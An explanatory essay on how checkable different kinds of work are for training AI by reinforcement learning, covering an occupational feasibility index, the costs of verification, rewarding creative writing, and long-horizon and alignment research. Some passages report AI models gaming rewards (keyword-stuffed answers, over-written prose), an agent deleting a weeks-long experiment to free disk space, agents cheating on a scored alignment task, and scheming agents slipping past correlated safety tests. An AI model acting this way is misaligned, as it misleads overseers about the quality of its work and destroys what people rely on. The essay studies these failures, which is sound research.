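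Better generated checkers can add tests that reject more bad work, which makes a pass stronger evidence that the work is good. If the check in the invented example let through only 2% of the bad work, work that passed would have a 98% chance of being good. But extra tests help only with faults that a test can detect. If a program that rejects misspelled essays also rejected those with broken links, it would still pass dull ones.

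### Scoring 17,951 tasks

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink come closest to measuring how much work is suitable for this kind of training. They start from O\*NET, a US database that breaks 894 occupations into 17,951 tasks. Language models, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the main annotator, then score how feasible it would be to build an environment in which AI could learn each task by reinforcement learning (RL). These scores form the RL Feasibility Index.

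The model first classifies each task by whether it requires physical work, and those that do get an index of zero. This excludes 43.9% of the tasks that received valid scores, including everything that dishwashers and stonemasons do. The index leaves these tasks out because it covers only environments that exist in software. They can still be easy to check, since anyone can see whether a plate is clean. The percentage is a share of the tasks listed in a database, not of working hours or wages.

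Each remaining task gets a score from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, where 10 is ideal for reinforcement learning:

| Dimension | What a high score means | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | a program can check the result | 5.2 |
| Simulability | a digital copy of the setting is cheap to build | 5.6 |
| Observability | the relevant information is in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | one instance of the task is much like another | 4.4 |
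| Decision depth | the task needs few decisions in sequence | 5.4 |
| Feedback | signals about performance are frequent and specific | 5.9 |
| Tool access | software can do the task without a graphical interface | 6.6 |
| Tangibility | the task leaves a result that someone can inspect | 6.6 |

The formula subtracts 1 from the average of the eight scores, divides by 9 and multiplies by 100, so a task with all ones gets 0 and a task with all tens gets 100. The averages in the table give (5.69 − 1)/9 × 100, or about 52, which is also the mean index of the tasks that don't need a body.

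Verification has the second-lowest average. At least a quarter of the non-physical tasks score 3 or less on it, or about 2,500 tasks, which is 14% of all tasks scored. This roughly indicates how much desk work resists checking, but it probably underestimates how much resists checking by a program, because the annotator was instructed to allow for rubrics, language-model judges, and methods that could plausibly arrive within five years. A task can therefore get a decent verification score even if no program can check it.

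Data entry, proofreading and payroll have some of the highest index scores, at 75 to 76. By seniority, the average rises from 37.0 for entry-level positions to 42.9 for mid-level ones, then falls to 34.2 for executives, the lowest of any level. This fits the idea that senior people do more work that is hard to check, but every position gets the average for its occupation, so the comparison can't show whether a senior accountant's work is harder to check than a junior accountant's. The model that scores the tasks is also instructed to consider the occupation, so drafting letters gets a different score for a chief executive than for a legal secretary. Some of the dip may therefore come from the model's assumptions about executives.

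A bigger problem is that averaging can hide a low verification score. A task that scores 2 on verification and 8 on the other seven criteria averages (2 + 7 × 8)/8 = 7.25, which gives an index of 69. That is well above the mean for desk work and almost as high as the tenth-ranked occupation, data warehousing specialists, at 70. If verification had also scored 8, the index would be 78. An obstacle that could make the task nearly impossible to train on therefore lowers the index by only about 8 points.

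Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task which is perfectly verifiable but impossible to simulate is no more suitable than one that is perfectly simulable but impossible to verify. This is a good reason to treat the two as equally important, but not to average them. The argument implies that training needs both, while an average lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. Using the lowest of the eight scores instead would give the example task an index of 11. That is probably too harsh, since trainers can work around some obstacles, such as an awkward interface, but it shows how much the index depends on the formula.

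In practice, the dimensions tend to rise and fall together, with a single common factor accounting for 69% of the variation in the scores. A task that scores eight on seven dimensions and two on the other is therefore probably unusual, and a different formula might not change the ranking of occupations very much. But one model gives all eight scores in a single response, so its general impression of a task may influence all of them. The results for counsellors suggest that this problem is real. Mental health counsellors and marriage and family therapists score 5 to 7 points above the median occupation, even though psychotherapy is the paper's own example of work that is hard to verify. Part of the explanation is that many physical tasks score zero, which lowers the median and makes it easy for desk jobs to exceed it.

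Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, produced very similar rankings of occupations, with correlations of 0.965 to 0.971 across the three pairs, so the ranking doesn't depend much on which model applies the rubric. The rubric itself could still be wrong, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink acknowledge that they have not yet compared the index with actual automation.

AI can still be useful for a job with a low index. An earlier index, by Eloundou and colleagues, measures whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. For non-physical tasks, the new index has essentially no correlation (−0.10) with the human-scored version of the earlier one. A model can save editors, writers and physicists, among others, a lot of time on work that is hard to turn into a training environment. A person can still check each draft, but it is difficult to score thousands of drafts without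 a person.

Benchmarks are probably a worse guide than O\*NET to how common such work is. *benchmarking real work*, a post on evaluating AI capabilities, argues that evaluations include too few tasks with unclear goals or results that are hard to check, and that such tasks are especially common in long software projects. If that is right, an agent's success on long benchmark tasks overstates how well it would do on long projects in general.

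### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini and colleagues approach the question through prices. In their model, a firm compares what it costs to automate a task with what it costs a person to verify the result. The cost to automate is the task's difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge, so it falls for every task as AI improves. The cost to verify is

wage × time until the result is known / the verifier's experience.

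The formula counts the whole wait, not just the hours spent checking, because the verifier is responsible for the outcome until the result is known. Experience reduces the cost because an expert can often anticipate the result. Suppose, in made-up units, that the wage is 1, experience is 2, and the firm will pay less than 3 for verification. A result that takes 4 months costs 1 × 4/2 = 2 to verify, so the firm pays for it. One that takes 10 months costs 5, so the firm doesn't. A verifier with twice the experience would lower that cost to 2.5 at the same wage, but raise it to 7.5 if she charged three times as much.

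The two costs divide work into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | safe industrial zone | runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | human artisan zone | pure tacit zone |

The runaway risk zone contains tasks that an agent can do cheaply but that nobody can afford to verify. Under the model, this zone will grow, because more computing power makes tasks cheaper to automate but doesn't make human verification cheaper. Verification may even become more expensive, because people gain the experience it requires partly by doing routine tasks, and firms that automate those tasks train fewer future experts. Halving average experience would double the cost of verifying everything.

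Catalini and colleagues use illustrative values in their diagrams and don't estimate how many real tasks belong in each zone. Their conclusion that people are the bottleneck follows partly from their definitions. They count any verification a program can do, such as running a unit test, as ordinary automated work, so the only verification left in their model is the part that still needs a person.

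The formula also covers only some of the obstacles. It handles cost and delay well, and the paper's broader version adds a term for information that is expensive to measure. But it assumes that the correct result eventually becomes known. If therapists will never agree on what counts as recovery, the time until the result is known would have to be infinite. And if verifiers share a bias, more experience may only make them more confident in the wrong answer.

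In the model, generated checkers and language-model judges count as AI that verifies AI. The cost of verification then also falls with computing power, and many more tasks appear affordable to verify. Catalini and colleagues call this an illusion, because a checker that resembles the agent is likely to miss the same faults. They represent the effect with a multiplier on how fast the agent's work drifts from what people want, and assume it is far greater than 1. That is plausible for some faults, but evidence from OpenComputer, where a language-model judge exposed dozens of errors in model-written checkers, suggests that it doesn't hold for all of them. A second check can correct a factual mistake, such as one about which database holds the tags, but models may be much more likely to share a mistake about whether a strategy is sound.

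## Can a program or a model judge taste in writing?

Fiction is hard to check automatically because readers disagree about it, its faults are hard to list in advance, and nobody can run a story like a program to see whether it works. Much everyday writing has some of the same problems. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI figures in which writing makes up about 40% of work-related messages.

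### What a program can check

Suppose the task is to write a story of 40 to 60 words about the last phone call ever made, with a title and two paragraphs. A program can count the words and paragraphs. It can also look for content taken from an existing story on the same subject, such as the terms "exchange", "daughter" and "dial tone", in that order. This story passes every check:

> **The Last Call**
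>
> Martin went to the telephone exchange. It was the last day for phones. He called his daughter, and they talked about the weather and then about dinner. The call ended, and he heard a dial tone. Martin was sad but hopeful. He went home.

Nothing is at stake in the call, and the narrator has to state Martin's feelings because nothing he does reveals them. A longer list of checks could ban the phrase "hopeful about the future", but the next dull story would just have a different phrase in its place.

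A program can also measure how much a text overlaps with a reference text. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that the two share. It scores a near copy of the reference well above a better story told in other words.

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses references more loosely. GPT-4o-mini writes the reference answers, picks out keywords for each main point, and writes small Python programs that check properties such as length and formatting. During training, a program finds the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, then divides its length by the larger of the two keyword counts. Martin's story has all three keywords in order, so it scores 3/3 = 1. A story that mentions the daughter before the exchange scores 2/3, even if it is better told that way. A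 story that goes through the three keywords twice scores 3/6 = 0.5.

When Jiang and colleagues left out this penalty for repetition and rewarded only the share of keywords present, the model wrote very long answers to fit more of them in. It averaged 17.8 on five benchmarks, compared with 31.1 with the penalty. The same small model scored 9.6 before any training, 26.7 after imitating the reference answers, and 28.8 after training with a separate model that scored its answers.

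These are all automatic benchmarks of general requests, so the gains don't show that anyone would enjoy the writing more. Jiang and colleagues say that the keywords implicitly capture tone. That may be true of an answer about tax law, where the right terms set the register, but it is hard to see how keywords could do this for Martin.

### Learning from readers' choices

A *reward model* is trained to predict which of two texts people prefer, and its score can serve as the reward. (Zhang and colleagues instead turn these pairs of texts into multiple-choice questions, so a program can check whether the model being trained picks the preferred text.) A reward model's quality depends heavily on where the preferences come from.

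In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge stories, using about 100,000 pairs. Only about 6,000 pairs directly reflect readers' behaviour. Each consists of two similar stories from Douban, a Chinese website, and the one with more readers counts as better. In another 30,000 or so, a language model damaged a human-written story, for example by changing its ending, and the original counts as better. About 10,000 compare two model-written continuations, one of them by a model that had seen the author's own continuation. In most of the remaining pairs, a language model chose the better story.

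The resulting 8-billion-parameter model picked the best of four stories 75.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-4o, the best existing model tested, scored 66.3%, and one general-purpose reward model scored only 14.9%. Existing models did much worse when the best story was by a person and the others were by language models. The benchmark measures human taste imperfectly, because language models first ranked most of the stories and people then verified the rankings. Where the models strongly disagreed, people did the ranking themselves.

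In a separate test that relied more directly on people, annotators ranked 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and several reward models each chose one story per premise. The new model's choice ranked below a rival model's in fewer than 30% of cases. But Xia and colleagues used the new model only to choose among finished stories. Training a writing model on its scores would be a harder test, because the writing model would learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

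In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a writing model using a reward model that explains its reasoning before choosing between two continuations of a story. They first fine-tuned the reward model on about 1,400 examples of reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which Gemini's choice matched the human label whichever continuation came first. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for matching the label and −1 for missing it. According to the main text, professional screenwriters labelled over 4,000 pairs, supplemented by pairs on which several models agreed. An appendix is less clear, because it first attributes the preferences to language models and then describes a mixture of human and model judgments.

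On 500 test pairs labelled by screenwriters, the reward model matched 68.3% of the labels, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a conventional reward model that gives a score without reasons. Li and colleagues then used the reward model to train a 72-billion-parameter writing model. For each prompt, one of the writing model's attempts served as a standard, and every other attempt received +1 if the reward model ranked it above the standard and −1 if not.

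Human annotators compared the results on 300 new prompts. They preferred the trained writer to its earlier version 72.4% of the time, and to a writer trained the same way but with the conventional reward model 62.7% of the time. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they preferred the trained writer 59.1% of the time and Gemini 25.4%, with the rest ties. This is good evidence that training with a better judge produces stories people like more, even if the judge disagrees with screenwriters about almost a third of pairs. The judge's mistakes matter less in training if they don't all favour the same kind of story.

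### A frontier judge with a rubric

*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 3 Flash to score every story against a detailed rubric instead of training a reward model. The rubric lists six merits, such as voice and character depth, and ten faults, such as cliché and over-explanation. The score is the points for merits (up to 100) minus the points for faults (up to 151), with a small bonus or deduction for anything the rubric leaves out. A program adds penalties for repetition and for missing the requested length.

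For just under $500, they trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on prompts for 1,388 published stories. Each group contained five attempts by the model and the human story, which gave the model a strong example to learn from. GPT-5.4 then used the rubric to score stories on new prompts. The model's average rose from 18.5 to 52.1, while human authors scored 68.7. Most of the gain came from the judge's scores, since the model reached 49.7 without the human stories in its groups. Fine-tuning the model to imitate those stories gave an average of −60.6, far below its score before training.

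Rajendhran and colleagues had two people each rate 60 pieces of writing without knowing which model wrote which. They calculated win rates from the overall scores, counting a tie as half a win. The trained model's win rate was 67.5% against the original model and 51.2%, effectively a draw, against Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size.

The difference was bigger when Gemini 3 Flash was the judge. In its pairwise comparisons, the trained model had a rating of 1419 and the larger model 1285, which corresponds to the trained model winning about 68% of the time. The prompts were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But Gemini 3 Flash had also supplied the training reward, so the trained model may have learned that judge's particular preferences along with more general skills.

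The prose gives some support to this suspicion. Rajendhran and colleagues added "overwrought language" to the list of faults after seeing that models trained on the merits wrote purple prose. The human raters still found the writing overloaded, with confusing transitions and contradictory details. In one story, a hacker describes the start of a first date in terms of handshakes, firewalls and packet loss. One rater thought the jargon worked but was slightly overused, while the other complained of learning almost nothing about the date.

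### One critic's taste

An editor with strong taste can't read every story a model writes in training. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) look for ways to correct a weaker grader using a small number of expert critiques. Qwen3-8B, a small model, writes 1,000-word stories and also serves as the grader. Claude Opus 4.1 stands in for the human expert, writing a detailed critique of a story and then giving it a score out of 100.

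Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points but took on the order of 100,000 scored stories. Training on the weak grader's scores recovered only 8% of that gain, or about 3 points, before the expert's scores began to fall. Ye and Benton therefore stop training at that point, collect new critiques, and use them to improve the grader before continuing.

They tried two ways of improving the grader. In the first, a strong model turned ten critiques into a rubric for the grader. Repeating this recovered up to 35% of the gain, or about 14 points, using around 3,000 expert samples. In the second, they fine-tuned the grader to reproduce the expert's full critiques, which recovered about 80%, or 31 points, with up to 20 times fewer samples than direct training. Graders trained only on the expert's scores, without the critiques, were much less robust.

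No human reader confirmed these results. The same model that stood in for the expert also measured the improvement, so the results show how well a weak grader can learn a strong model's judgments. A human critic would also be slower. If each critique took ten minutes, 3,000 would take 500 hours.

### Do readers agree, and can a judge predict them?

The word "taste" covers three separate questions: whether readers agree with one another, whether a judge can predict what a given reader will like, and whether writing for the average reader makes stories more alike.

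The two people who rated the *POLARIS* stories agreed only moderately. One gave a story set in Osaka a 4 despite saying that many of its puns fell flat and the dialogue became awkward. The other said the story was like talking with a friend who loves music, but gave it a 3.

This disagreement limits how well any judge can do. Suppose two readers prefer the same story in 70% of pairs. In the other 30%, a judge that names one winner must agree with one reader and disagree with the other, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 70% + 15% = 85%. The storytelling reward model's 68.3% looks fairly good against a ceiling of 85%, but mediocre against 100%. Researchers often settle disagreements before they measure a judge, as Xia and colleagues did by having a senior annotator decide between conflicting rankings. This produces one answer for each story but hides how many readers would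 reject it.

A judge can also match people without having any taste if the better text is longer or has fewer mistakes. WritingPreferenceBench tests taste more directly because it focuses on preferences that depend on subjective qualities such as style, creativity and emotional effect. Chen, Dong and colleagues included 526 of its pairs in LongJudgeBench, a benchmark for judges of long texts (*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, 2026). Judges agreed with people 57.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

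Giving the judges a rubric barely changed their average accuracy, which went from 57.7% to 57.8%, although GPT-5.2 gained 4.6 points. On a set of research reports, rubrics raised average accuracy from 54.8% to 70.8%. This is probably because a rubric helps when people already agree on what makes a report good, and helps much less when they disagree about the criteria.

Many verdicts also depended on which story the judge saw first. The table shows agreement without a rubric and how often the verdict flipped when Chen and colleagues swapped the two stories. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two, ignoring ties and failed responses. A judge that flips gets one of its two verdicts right, so it scores 50% on those pairs. The rest of its score must come from the pairs where it was consistent.

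| Judge | Agreement with people | Verdict flipped | Agreement when consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

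Kimi-K2.6 was the most consistent judge but agreed with people on little more than half the pairs, so a consistent judge does not necessarily match people's taste. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was consistent on only 38% of pairs but matched people on about 72% of those. Trainers could therefore keep only its consistent verdicts and still have a useful signal, though they would learn nothing from most pairs. Newer models may do better, but general ability did not reliably predict performance in this group, since GPT-5.2 did worse than the older Qwen3-32B.

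None of these figures measures how well a judge can predict one particular person's taste. Douban readership reflects the preferences of a crowd, and the screenwriters' labels those of a profession. Ye and Benton come closest, and their results suggest that a small model can learn one critic's taste if the critic is fairly consistent and writes thousands of critiques. A novelist who wanted a grader for her own drafts might be willing to write only five, and putting five sample critiques into a single grading prompt was largely ineffective in their experiments.

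### Does the judge share the writer's taste?

Writers and judges are often language models with similar training. If that training makes a model write in familiar phrases, it might also make the model prefer them when judging and give lower scores to more original writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (*Is the Judge Its Twin?*, 2026) tested this on OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Each copy wrote stories for ten prompts and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

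They measured predictability by having another language model read each story one token at a time. The surprise at each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reading model gave it. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 10% has a surprise of 2.30. The story's score is the average over all its tokens. After fine-tuning on example answers, Zephyr's stories were 24.9% less surprising than the base model's, and OLMo-2's were 9.2% less.

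The judges changed much less. Nik Khah and Bahreini estimated how a story's predictability affected each judge's choice, allowing for length. OLMo-2's base model already slightly preferred predictable stories. This preference raised the more predictable story's chance of winning in a typical pair by about 2.3 percentage points before the later training and about 2.8 after all of it. Zephyr's final judge preferred less predictable stories, if it had any preference. With ten prompts, the study can't rule out that training modestly increased the preference for predictable stories. The statistical upper limit on that increase was about 5 percentage points for the most different pairs.

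This is compatible with Xia and colleagues' finding that existing reward models favour model-written stories over human ones. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured only how post-training changes a judge, and a judge could already have picked up that preference in pretraining. Their judges were also small models, and none judged stories written by a model from its own family.

Training did, however, make the judges unreliable when asked which text was more "creative". To check that the judges could do the task at all, Nik Khah and Bahreini paired stories with copies whose words were in random order. When asked which was more creative, the base OLMo-2 model chose the real story in 95% of pairs and the base Zephyr model in 88%. After fine-tuning on example answers, OLMo-2 chose the real story in 47% of pairs and Zephyr in 13%, so Zephyr usually chose the scrambled text. When asked which was better,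 the fine-tuned OLMo-2 chose the real story in 97% of pairs and the fine-tuned Zephyr in 88%.

Nik Khah and Bahreini suspect that this version of Zephyr treated "creative" as "unusual", and scrambled text is very unusual. The other trained judges mostly answered "A", whichever story came first. Their choices still varied on real pairs, so the failure could be hard to notice in training. The scrambling test needs no human labels, so anyone who puts "creativity" in a rubric can run it first.

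### Does writing for the average reader reduce variety?

A judge could predict the average reader perfectly and still make stories more alike. Suppose 60 out of 100 readers prefer plain prose and 40 prefer ornate prose. A reward model trained on their choices will correctly predict that plain prose wins most comparisons, so it will score plain stories higher. A model that writes to maximise this score will write plain prose every time, and 40 readers will never get what they like. A penalty for drifting from the starting model would keep some ornate stories, but their number would be limited by how often the starting model writes them.

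The measurements are less clear-cut than the example. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that the stories became less surprising to an outside reading model, but almost all of that drop came when the models were trained to imitate example answers, before any preference training. Preference training then made the stories very slightly more surprising to the outside model, but less surprising to the family's own trained model. They also cite a 2026 paper by Karouzos and colleagues, which found that imitation is a major source of lost diversity, and the 2025 work that introduced the term *typicality bias*, which attributes the loss partly to human raters favouring familiar text.

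Ye and Benton saw a more drastic loss when they continued training on the expert's scores after the 39-point gain. The writer went into mode collapse, meaning it kept producing much the same thing. They had to choose by hand when to stop training, so even the maximum they compare their other methods against depends on a judgment about how much sameness is too much.

Jiang and colleagues found no such loss of variety with keyword rewards. They sampled five answers to each prompt and measured how many word sequences the answers shared, using Self-BLEU, where a lower score means more variety. Their model scored 24.0, compared with 23.7 for the version its developer had already trained to follow instructions. However, five stories could share few word sequences and still have the same plot, such as a lonely man making a last phone call.

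Making each story less predictable is not an easy way to restore variety. When Nik Khah and Bahreini increased the randomness of Zephyr's word choices, some stories stopped making sense. In one, a character asks how a river that hasn't existed for centuries can be missing from a map. They also paired stories that were written at the normal setting but happened to differ in predictability. They read eight pairs from the two experiments without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. When they asked Zephyr for an improbable story, the results were, if anything, slightly more predictable, with many apocalypses, last calls and hidden rooms.

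## Can long-horizon judgment be checked?

Long-horizon judgment means choosing what to work on, weighing evidence and planning under uncertainty, where the quality of a decision becomes clear late or never. For example, a restaurant owner deciding whether to open a second branch has to compare it with other uses for the money, work out how much she can infer about next year from one good summer, and plan for rents and competitors she can't predict. If she opens the branch, she may wait three years to learn whether it was a good idea, and if she doesn't, she may never find out.

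### Long tasks with a testable end

Length alone doesn't make a task hard to check. A checker can test a program in the same few seconds whether an agent spent ten minutes or a week writing it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, mention an earlier experiment in which an agent built an iPhone app and released it on its own. This took many steps, but anyone can open the app and see whether it works.

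A long task does leave more room for harm that the final check misses. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In one run, the disk filled up while the agent was building a project, so the agent deleted the largest directory it could find. The run counted as solved, but the directory held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. It would be easy to write a checker that looks for deleted files, if someone thought of it, but much harder to write one for the restaurant owner's decision.

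*Benchmarking real work* criticises benchmarks for including too few fuzzy tasks. This shortage can distort estimates of a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The post's main example is HCAST, a set of software tasks used for these estimates. The post's sequel, *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, explains why grouping tasks by length doesn't solve the problem. If a model fails more often on fuzzy two-hour tasks than on clean ones, its score depends on how many of each the benchmark includes.

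For example, suppose a model completes 60% of clean eight-hour tasks and 20% of fuzzy ones. On a benchmark where 90% of the tasks are clean, it scores 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%, so its time horizon appears to exceed eight hours. In a job where half the tasks are fuzzy, it would complete only 40%, and its time horizon would be shorter than eight hours. The size of the error is unclear, because nobody knows the real mix of clean and fuzzy tasks, and the evidence that models do worse on fuzzy tasks of the same length is still mostly anecdotal.

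*benchmarking real work* suggests collecting fuzzy tasks from engineers' ordinary work. Before starting a task, an engineer saves a copy of the project and a rough statement of intent. After she finishes, a language model turns these into a full task with criteria for a judge. Because she has just done the work, she can probably grade an agent's version in less than 5% of the time the task took her.

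This still leaves out strategy documents and exploratory research. The post suggests testing the skills they require indirectly, through larger projects with clear goals that an agent can't reach without setting sensible priorities. That works if bad priorities spoil the result before the project ends. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* also recommends giving up some rigour to try AI on people's regular work, and compares the current approach to "searching under the streetlight".

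### Alignment research as the hard case

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) apply the problem to alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. They consider a plan in which AI agents take over more and more of this research, and each agent helps people work out whether the next one is safe. Each round produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agent is not scheming, and argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong.

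They place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Experts reliably agree on what is correct in crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. Some fuzzy tasks are also easy to supervise. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, even if they can't specify how. Their concern is the fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, which include much of scientific research. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that light was supposed to travel through, despite a lack of evidence for it.

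Alignment research contains many tasks that resist automatic checking because researchers can't directly measure what they care about. They can't put a very capable agent in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. Instead, they use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and someone has to judge how much the results reveal about what the agent would do in that position. Even work that seems well defined requires judgment about which bad behaviours to look for and how to interpret an odd transcript.

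If people's ratings provide the reward, training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why errors may be harder to find in AI research than in human research. Agents may make mistakes that a person wouldn't, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test to the model taking it. They can also produce more work than anyone has time to read carefully, and may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow. Copies of the same model are likely to share mistakes.

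Science usually recovers from errors like these. Physicists gave up the aether after the Michelson–Morley experiment and Einstein's theory of special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't count on the same process, because people might discover that an assessment was too optimistic only after deploying a dangerous agent.

The paper's central argument is more convincing for future agents than for current ones. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in today's models is often easy to catch, so each generation provides some safe feedback. But someone still has to judge whether lessons from one generation apply to a more capable one. The paper gives good reason to expect that some serious errors would survive review, but it doesn't measure how often.

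### Adding up correlated evidence

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

Suppose three tests for scheming each miss a scheming agent 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. If the tests share a flaw, that chance can be as high as 10%.

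| How the misses are related | Chance that all three tests miss |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% |
| Any two tests look independent, but whenever two miss, so does the third | 1% |
| Half of each test's misses come from one shared flaw | about 5% |
| All three tests always miss together | 10% |

Whether the tests miss scheming independently has a large effect on the final assessment. Suppose researchers initially put the chance that the agent is scheming at 20%, and an honest agent always passes. After three passes, that chance falls to about 1 in 4,000 if the tests are independent, but only to about 1 in 40 if they always miss together.

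Each test misses 10% of the time in every row of the table, so studying the tests separately can't show which row applies. Researchers would need to run all three on many agents known to be scheming. They could build artificial examples, but would then have to judge whether real scheming agents would escape the tests for the same reasons. A program can do the multiplication, but someone has to estimate how much the tests' misses overlap.

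Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents for such judgments. One is to train on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over to the harder one. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might also become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent will learn to predict a poor measure. And nobody can confirm that the skill has carried over without some way of scoring the harder task.

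The other is *scalable oversight*, which includes methods that break a hard judgment into smaller parts that people can check. For instance, two agents might debate a claim while a person judges only the point on which the argument depends. This helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. But a safety assessment requires recombining parts whose errors are correlated, and current methods don't have a good way to do that.

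### One model, with and without a score

Two studies of agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 suggest how much a measurable target can help. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents no such target. They gave them the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and access to graphics processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

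The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But they were bad at deciding what to try and when to give up. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent used small experiments to rule out six approaches within fourteen hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the original authors called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

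The agents did get feedback from their own AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, as they needed to. The AI reviewer's record is weak evidence that it could provide a reward for training. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

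A repeat of the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had similar results, although that agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. Two questions are still a very small sample, and newer models may do better. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But the faults included hand-picked data and papers that exceeded the page limit, so reviewer bias is unlikely to explain the rejections.

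In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the same model problems with clear scores. They chose ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth), and found several benchmarks for each. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours.

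The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on the benchmarks, so an agent couldn't do well by ignoring one of them. If a method closed 40% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average would be about 27%, but the geometric mean would be zero. The evaluation also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The top-scoring methods beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures for which experienced human researchers had proposed methods, the best agent method beat the best human one. That comparison favours the agents, because each researcher had up to eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.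 Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, most of which was rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

Together, the studies suggest that Opus 4.8 can do useful research when it gets a fairly reliable score every half hour, and that it struggles when it has to decide for itself whether an idea has failed. But this isn't a controlled comparison. Chen and colleagues set narrower problems and allowed many more attempts, and improving a small model is easier than getting a paper accepted at NeurIPS.

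People had also made some of the hardest judgments before the successful agents started, including which failures mattered and which benchmarks measured them. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and note that the agents have no target if a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

### Learning from forecasts

The restaurant owner's branch will eventually make or lose money, so perhaps judgment is hard to check only in the short term. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) write in *Future-as-Label*, "Time creates free supervision." Forecasting is the best case for this view, because forecasters have to weigh incomplete evidence and their forecasts can later be checked against what happened.

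A model can be trained to forecast using events that have already happened, so training doesn't have to wait for new ones. Turtel and colleagues used 5,120 questions about events that took place after the period covered by the model's pretraining. The model saw news from before each forecast date and estimated the probability of an event days or weeks later.

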